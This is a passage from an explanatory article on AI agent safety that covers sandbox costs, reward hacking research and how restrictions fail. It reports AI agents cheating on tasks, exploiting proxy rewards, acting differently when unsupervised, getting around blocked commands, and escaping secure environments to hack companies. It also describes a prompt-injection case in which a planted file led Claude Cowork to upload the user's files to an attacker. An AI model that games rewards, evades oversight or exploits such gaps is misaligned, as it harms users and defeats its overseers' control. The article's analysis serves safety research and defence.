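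A reviewer that read only the conversation and the command blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, while Caper, which saw the effects, blocked 1.0%. The improvement was smaller on SABER, a more varied benchmark, where harm fell from 14.8% of tasks with auto mode to 10.0% with Caper inside Claude Code.

Caper can't undo anything that leaves the computer, so the trial has to run without a real network connection. A malicious program could also detect the trial and behave well until it ends. The researchers didn't test attackers who adapt in this way.

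### When data leaves through an approved address

Agents often need some network access, so developers give the sandbox a list of approved addresses. Claude Cowork has to reach Anthropic's servers to work, and an outside researcher showed how an attacker could exploit this. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions, and Claude followed them by uploading other files from the folder to the attacker's account with Anthropic. The sandbox allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the list.

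Approving an address therefore gives the agent access to every function available there. For Cowork, that included uploading files to anyone's Anthropic account. An allowlist that permits `send_money` without checking the recipient has the same problem.

Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a checkpoint inside the virtual machine. It lets a request through to Anthropic's servers only if it uses the credentials issued for that session, so the agent can no longer upload files to a stranger's account. The checkpoint has to run on the user's side because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's.

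The repair works because Anthropic controls the service and knows what a legitimate request looks like. Sites that host content from many users are harder to restrict. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code says the sandbox's network filter checks the address but not the traffic, and warns against broad approvals for sites such as GitHub. Blocking all of GitHub would prevent leaks through it but also stop much ordinary programming work.

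### What sandboxes cost

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how much work a sandbox prevents. They gave 12 coding agents 89 tasks under three sets of restrictions, with three attempts per task. Seven tasks were impossible under the strictest restrictions. The table shows the results for the other 82.

| Restrictions | Solved | Ran out of time | Wrong solution |
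|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% |
| No administrator rights | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% |
| Also limited files and network | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% |

Removing administrator rights accounted for 5.6 of the 7.4 points lost. The strictest setup tightened privileges further but still let agents connect to 205 addresses that developers commonly use, and that access probably helped limit the additional loss.

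The effect varied between agents. Across all 89 tasks, Grok 4.5 lost 7.1 percentage points but became 167% more expensive to run, while Claude Sonnet 5 lost 18.3 points and became 21% more expensive. Agents often spent the extra money on workarounds, such as building a tool from its source code when they couldn't install it.

These losses probably overstate the effect on everyday programming. The benchmark was designed for agents with full control of the machine, and many of its tasks involve installing software. On the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked under the strictest rules, success fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The agents also received no warning about the restrictions and couldn't ask for exceptions. A product that allows exceptions would lose less work, but a person or an automated system would have to review the requests.

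Sandboxes also need maintenance because, as Anthropic notes, each new capability requires configuration, and anything that needs the network or the rest of the computer weakens the isolation. In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, so the product became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's control program outside and kept only code execution inside. It also moved out the tools that users install on their own computers, partly because some need to work with other software there. Those tools now run without the virtual machine's protection.

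The same isolation can hide an agent's activity from security staff. Companies often use software that monitors each computer for signs of an attack, but this software can't detect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, which helps them investigate an attack but not stop one in progress.

Agents can produce more useful logs than ordinary security software, because they can record the reason for an action as well as the action. In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI (2026) describes logs that include the user's request, approval decisions, tool results and blocked connections. When the company's security software reports unusual behaviour by Codex, an AI system reads these logs and passes its analysis to the security team. The logs can also contain source code and other confidential material, so this logging is off by default in Codex,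 and users who turn it on have to protect the logs.

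## What changes as the optimiser gets stronger

The break-even penalty depends on how often a detector catches violations, and an agent can learn which violations the detector misses. A restriction depends on a list or a model that somebody wrote, and an agent can look for gaps in the list. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard and skilfully a training process or an agent searches for higher reward, and increasing it affects penalties and restrictions differently.

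A *proxy reward* is the measurable reward used in training, which may differ from what the designers want (the *true reward*). *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains why the two diverge under strong optimisation. A proxy reduces many goals to one number, so very different behaviours can earn the same score. For example, a flawed judge may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same mark. Early in training, a higher score usually means better work. Later, the policy moves towards outputs that were rare in the judge's training data, where the judge's scores are least reliable.

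### Larger models and the wrong reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) measured this effect in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using small agents that predate today's language-model agents. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated environments, trained agents on the proxies and scored the agents on the true reward. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment.

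| Environment | Proxy rewards tested | True reward fell as models grew | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Epidemic policy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Atari game Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin for a diabetic patient | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, the designers want short journeys, but the proxy measures average speed. Suppose 19 cars are on a one-kilometre road and a car controlled by the agent is waiting to join. If it merges, everyone slows to 20 m/s and each journey takes 50 seconds. If it waits on the ramp for ten minutes, the other 19 cars drive at 25 m/s. The average speed during the wait, counting the stationary car, is 23.75 m/s, so the proxy improves even though the average journey rises to 70 seconds.

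Smaller networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop their cars on the ramp. The switch happened abruptly at a certain network size, so tests on a smaller model would have given little warning. Checking whether the proxy and the true reward usually agree would also have given little warning, because the two were strongly correlated in most of the tasks, even where the agents exploited the difference.

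The five failures aren't equally convincing. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their true reward is the patient's expected cost. At their prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. A patient who cares more about health than money would prefer the larger network.

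Larger networks also helped when pursuing the proxy tended to raise the true reward. One Atari proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks generally flew better and so did well on both. The other Atari proxy gave too little weight to smooth flying. Larger networks did not lower the true reward there, but with longer training it rose at first and then fell while the proxy kept rising.

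Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller policy that people had approved. Each detector they report did at best slightly better than chance on at least one of five tasks.

### A coarser action space

One of the experiments changed the action space and kept the reward the same. The agent controlled each car's acceleration, and the software rounded its choice to the nearest multiple of a step size $\varepsilon$. With a step of 1 m/s², a choice of 0.4 becomes 0 and −1.7 becomes −2. If accelerations range from −5 to +5, the agent has 11 options with a step of 1 and 101 with a step of 0.1.

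As the steps became finer, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant but the true reward fell. Designers who rely on penalties may therefore find that a reward that worked with crude controls stops working after a hardware upgrade, even if the training algorithm and the network stay the same.

The result is encouraging for designers who rely on restrictions. They can round an agent's actions without knowing which ones are harmful, yet agents with these coarser controls scored higher on the true reward, which measures what the designers wanted.

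The evidence comes from one traffic environment and one network size, though. Rounding also didn't rule out the bad strategy, since a car can still stop on the ramp with coarse braking. Coarse control probably made the proxy harder to exploit, but Pan and colleagues didn't isolate the reason. Rounding can itself be dangerous. A car that must brake at 2.4 m/s² to stop in time would brake at only 2 m/s² after rounding to whole numbers.

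### How far to push a learned reward

For language models, the proxy is often a reward model trained on human comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as a language model gets higher scores from such a reward model. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels.

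They measured optimisation by how far the model's probabilities had moved from where they started. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero for an unchanged model, and $d$ is its square root. They tried reinforcement learning and also *best-of-n* sampling, in which the model writes $n$ responses and the software keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The gold score followed these curves:

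$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gain, and $\beta$ describes the damage from optimising too far. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. The table uses the illustrative values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ and computes the divergence exactly as $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

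| Responses to choose from | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Beyond about 1,400 responses, choosing from more makes the selected response worse, although its proxy score keeps rising. Larger reward models and more comparison data raised the peak quality of the selected response.

The size of the model being trained made little difference. The gold score of a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as that of one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. This compares only two sizes, but it differs from the traffic result, possibly because the larger driving models found a different strategy, while the larger language model mostly started out better and had less to gain.

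Gao and colleagues also tested a common safeguard, which subtracts a penalty from the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. The penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It limited the damage, but the responses were no better at any given distance from the starting point. They caution that this may depend on their training settings.

Developers therefore have to know when to stop. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, relate the stopping point to the amount of comparison data. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the largest divergence that training allows, they prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

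$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread in quality between responses, and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term comes from a counting argument. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and give no information about the rest. The model can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant response among those $2M$, and the best of $N$ draws from a bell curve beats the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$.

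With 300,000 comparisons and $p$ at 1%, the logarithm is 8.7, so allowing a divergence much above 8.7 can't raise the limit on the gain and risks letting the optimiser exploit the proxy's errors. Ten times as much data raises the logarithm to 11.0, which raises the limit by only 12%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the square-root formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation.

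Both sets of results describe average quality. A penalty for a rare, serious harm has to be accurate on the unusual outputs where a learned reward is least reliable, and a good average score is little evidence that it will be.

### More training in the grid worlds

Çağatan and Zhao, whose text version of the off-switch grid appeared earlier, also trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four other grid worlds. The models received only the observed reward, while the researchers kept a hidden score that also counted what the designers care about.

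In Absent Supervisor, the short route to the goal crosses a forbidden square. The agent loses reward for crossing it only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score counts the violation either way. In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps and earns reward for entering arrow squares in the right direction, but it can earn that reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow instead.

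| Grid world | Model size | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 7 billion | about 25 | about 10 |
| Absent Supervisor | 14 billion | about 40 | about 25 |
| Boat Race | 7 and 14 billion | about 22 | about 0 |

The first row covers only two of the three training runs because the third stalled, and the 14-billion-parameter runs ended before training had fully converged. Before training, models of every size scored near the bottom on both measures, with no such gap between the measures, so the gap came from training on the observed reward.

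More training didn't stop the models from taking the shortcut. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of attempts, four in this study, and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. If a model attempts a full lap once in 1,000 runs, 0.4% of groups will contain such an attempt. In the other groups, the algorithm reinforces the higher-scoring versions of the shortcut. The models were competent enough to find the nearest reward immediately, so they soon stopped trying anything else.

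Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies:

- Scoring individual steps instead of whole attempts changed nothing, because the attempts still contained no good alternative to compare with.
- A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but didn't prevent it.
- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two made no difference.
- A small bonus for varied output had no effect on the shortcuts, and a bonus ten times larger made the text incoherent.

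Better exploration might still fix Boat Race, where the researchers estimate that laps earn more observed reward than the shortcut. It can't fix Absent Supervisor, because the forbidden route earns more when nobody is watching, and a better search would only find it sooner. Designers would have to penalise the violation every time, or mask the move onto the forbidden square.

Where the observed reward matched the goal, training mostly worked as intended. In Distributional Shift, where the agent must avoid lava after the layout changes, models of all sizes improved, and the improvement carried over to the test. The exception was Island Navigation, where the smaller models learned to walk into the water, ending the episode to avoid the 1-point penalty for each further step. In one run, a 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal instead.

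### Do more capable models cheat more?

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 current models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines these rates with figures from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
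|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These rates don't rise with capability. Some of the strongest models cheat least, and the highest rate belongs to a model from Google's cheaper Flash line. Newer models also cheated less than older ones from the same developer. Claude Opus's rate fell from 14.1% in version 5 to 4.1% in version 5.5, and every Gemini 4 model in the test cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The order of the models with the lowest rates is uncertain, since the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but chance can't explain the gap between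 4% and 63%. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which earlier tested 13 frontier models with tools, also found rates as low as 0%.

The traffic experiments are consistent with this. Pan and colleagues kept the reward fixed and made the agent stronger, whereas developers can change the rewards, the detectors and the training tasks between releases. The tracker measures the combined result, so it can't isolate the effect of capability, but it does show that a capable model doesn't have to cheat often.

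A low rate of cheating on one benchmark doesn't carry over to every task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites the evaluation group METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of programming tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to search agents' transcripts for prohibited actions, and it treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor misses some, including cheats good enough to fool it.

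At a rate of 0.8%, an agent that carries out 10,000 tasks cheats about 80 times. The rate also doesn't measure how much damage each cheat does. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI warns that more capable models could find cheats that do more harm and are harder to detect, so the consequences could grow even if the rate stays constant.

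### Approving every action doesn't approve the plan

Restrictions don't depend on how the agent scores its options, but a stronger agent can make better use of the options that remain. An agent that takes twenty steps with ten permitted actions can carry out $10^{20}$ different sequences. A reviewer can look at the ten actions in an afternoon, but checking every sequence would take about three million years, even for a computer that checked a million per second. A weak agent tries a few sequences haphazardly, while a strong one can search for the few that earn the most reward.

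Suppose a payment agent may send at most $100 per transfer. Each transfer passes the check, so fifty of them move $5,000. The rule needs a running total. If $S$ is the amount sent so far, the checker should allow a transfer of $x$ dollars only when

$$x \le 100 \quad \text{and} \quad S + x \le 500$$

and then add $x$ to $S$. The details of the total matter as much as its size.

| Rule, in addition to $100 per transfer | Most the agent can send in 50 transfers |
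|---|---|
| None | $5,000 |
| $500 in total | $500 |
| $500 per day, over ten days | $5,000 |
| $500 for each of ten sub-agents | $5,000 |

Timing can also defeat a limit on total spending. Suppose the limit is $500 and $400 has been spent. If two sub-agents each request $100 at the same moment, both requests may pass before either one updates the total. To prevent this, the software has to reserve the money before it approves the transfer. The limit also blocks some legitimate payments, since the agent couldn't pay the last of a user's six $90 bills.

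The induction proof for safe action sets covers all $10^{20}$ sequences with one check per step, but only for harms that show in the state the checker tracks. If that state doesn't include a running total, the fiftieth transfer looks the same as the first. Adding the total restores the proof for money sent by transfer, but the proof still doesn't cover purchases made with another tool or any other gradual harm that nobody thought to track.

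### Four ways a restriction fails

| Failure | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The list of blocked commands lacks one that does the same job | Refuse everything that isn't on an allowlist |
| Wrong model of the world | The checker assumes dry roads | Allow for worse conditions, and measure them |
| Combination | Fifty small transfers | Track totals and where data came from |
| Influence | The agent persuades someone else to act | Limit messages, and verify requests independently |

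Leaving out a restriction becomes a bigger problem as agents improve. Anthropic reports that its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. MIRI reports that after the Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub, agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

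Suppose there are 100 ways to reach some forbidden result and a denylist blocks 97 of them. An agent that tries one at random succeeds 3% of the time, and one that tries twenty succeeds 49% of the time. Stopping the agent after three refusals, as Claude Code's auto mode does, limits its chance of success to about 9%. But an agent that can work out which routes the denylist misses succeeds on its first attempt, with no refusals to alert anyone. An allowlist is safer here because it blocks any route its author didn't foresee, unless one of its entries is too broad.

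A strong agent can also learn to seek out situations where the checker's model is wrong. Suppose a delivery robot's checker overestimates the grip on 1% of a city's pavements. A robot that chose routes at random would spend 1% of its time there. But the checker permits higher speeds on those pavements than it should, so routes across them are faster. If the reward favours quick deliveries, training will steer the robot towards those pavements. Langlois and Everitt describe this adversarial state incentive.

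Different actions can also be harmful in combination. An agent may be allowed to read a salary file and to post in a public channel. Each action is harmless on its own, but together they can leak the salaries. Systems that track where data came from, such as CaMeL, can block the post, but agents complete fewer tasks with them.

Influence over people is the hardest failure to prevent with a rule. The payment agent with a $500 limit can still tell its user that a $5,000 invoice is overdue. If the user pays it by hand, the user has authorised the payment and the agent has only sent a message. A wrong invoice number could cause this as easily as deliberate deception. Limiting the agent to a few fixed messages would reduce the risk, but would also stop it from explaining a real problem.

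Permitted messages can also spread bad behaviour between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents that shared a record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

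These agents were copying an example, which is easier than being persuaded. The result is still evidence against relying on detection and penalties alone, because a rejected cheat stays in the record, where other agents can read it. Vaid concludes that catching a cheat isn't enough once other agents have seen it. Deleting rejected work from the shared record would be a simple restriction, but it would also hide honest failures that teammates could learn from.

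### Limiting reach instead of routes

The usual response to unforeseen routes is to limit what the agent can reach, as a sandbox does. Designers then have to list the things worth protecting, which are much fewer than the ways of getting at them.

The argument for limiting what an agent can do is strongest when the thing it might misuse is absent. Even a very capable agent can't read a password that isn't on the machine. The argument is weaker when the thing is behind a barrier, because the barrier is software and a more capable agent is better at finding faults in software. The designers don't need to foresee the agent's route, but the barrier must have no flaw the agent can exploit. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments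 and hacked into companies.

Some parts of the barrier are more reliable than others. In Anthropic's products, the widely used isolation software has been dependable, and the part that failed was a network filter Anthropic had written itself. The isolation software had withstood skilled attackers since before AI agents existed, so it has been tested far more than any new filter.

Most useful agents need openings in the barrier, such as approved addresses they can reach. Designers then have to foresee what an agent could do at each address, as the Claude Cowork incident showed. This is a smaller version of the problem of unforeseen routes. The barrier also doesn't stop a user outside it from acting on the agent's advice.

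As agents improve, their developers have reasons to give them more access. In a May 2026 post, Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By the time of the post, such access was routine because the agents had become useful enough to justify it. Better training had made failures less likely, but a single failure could do more damage. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release one model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged the possible damage too great.
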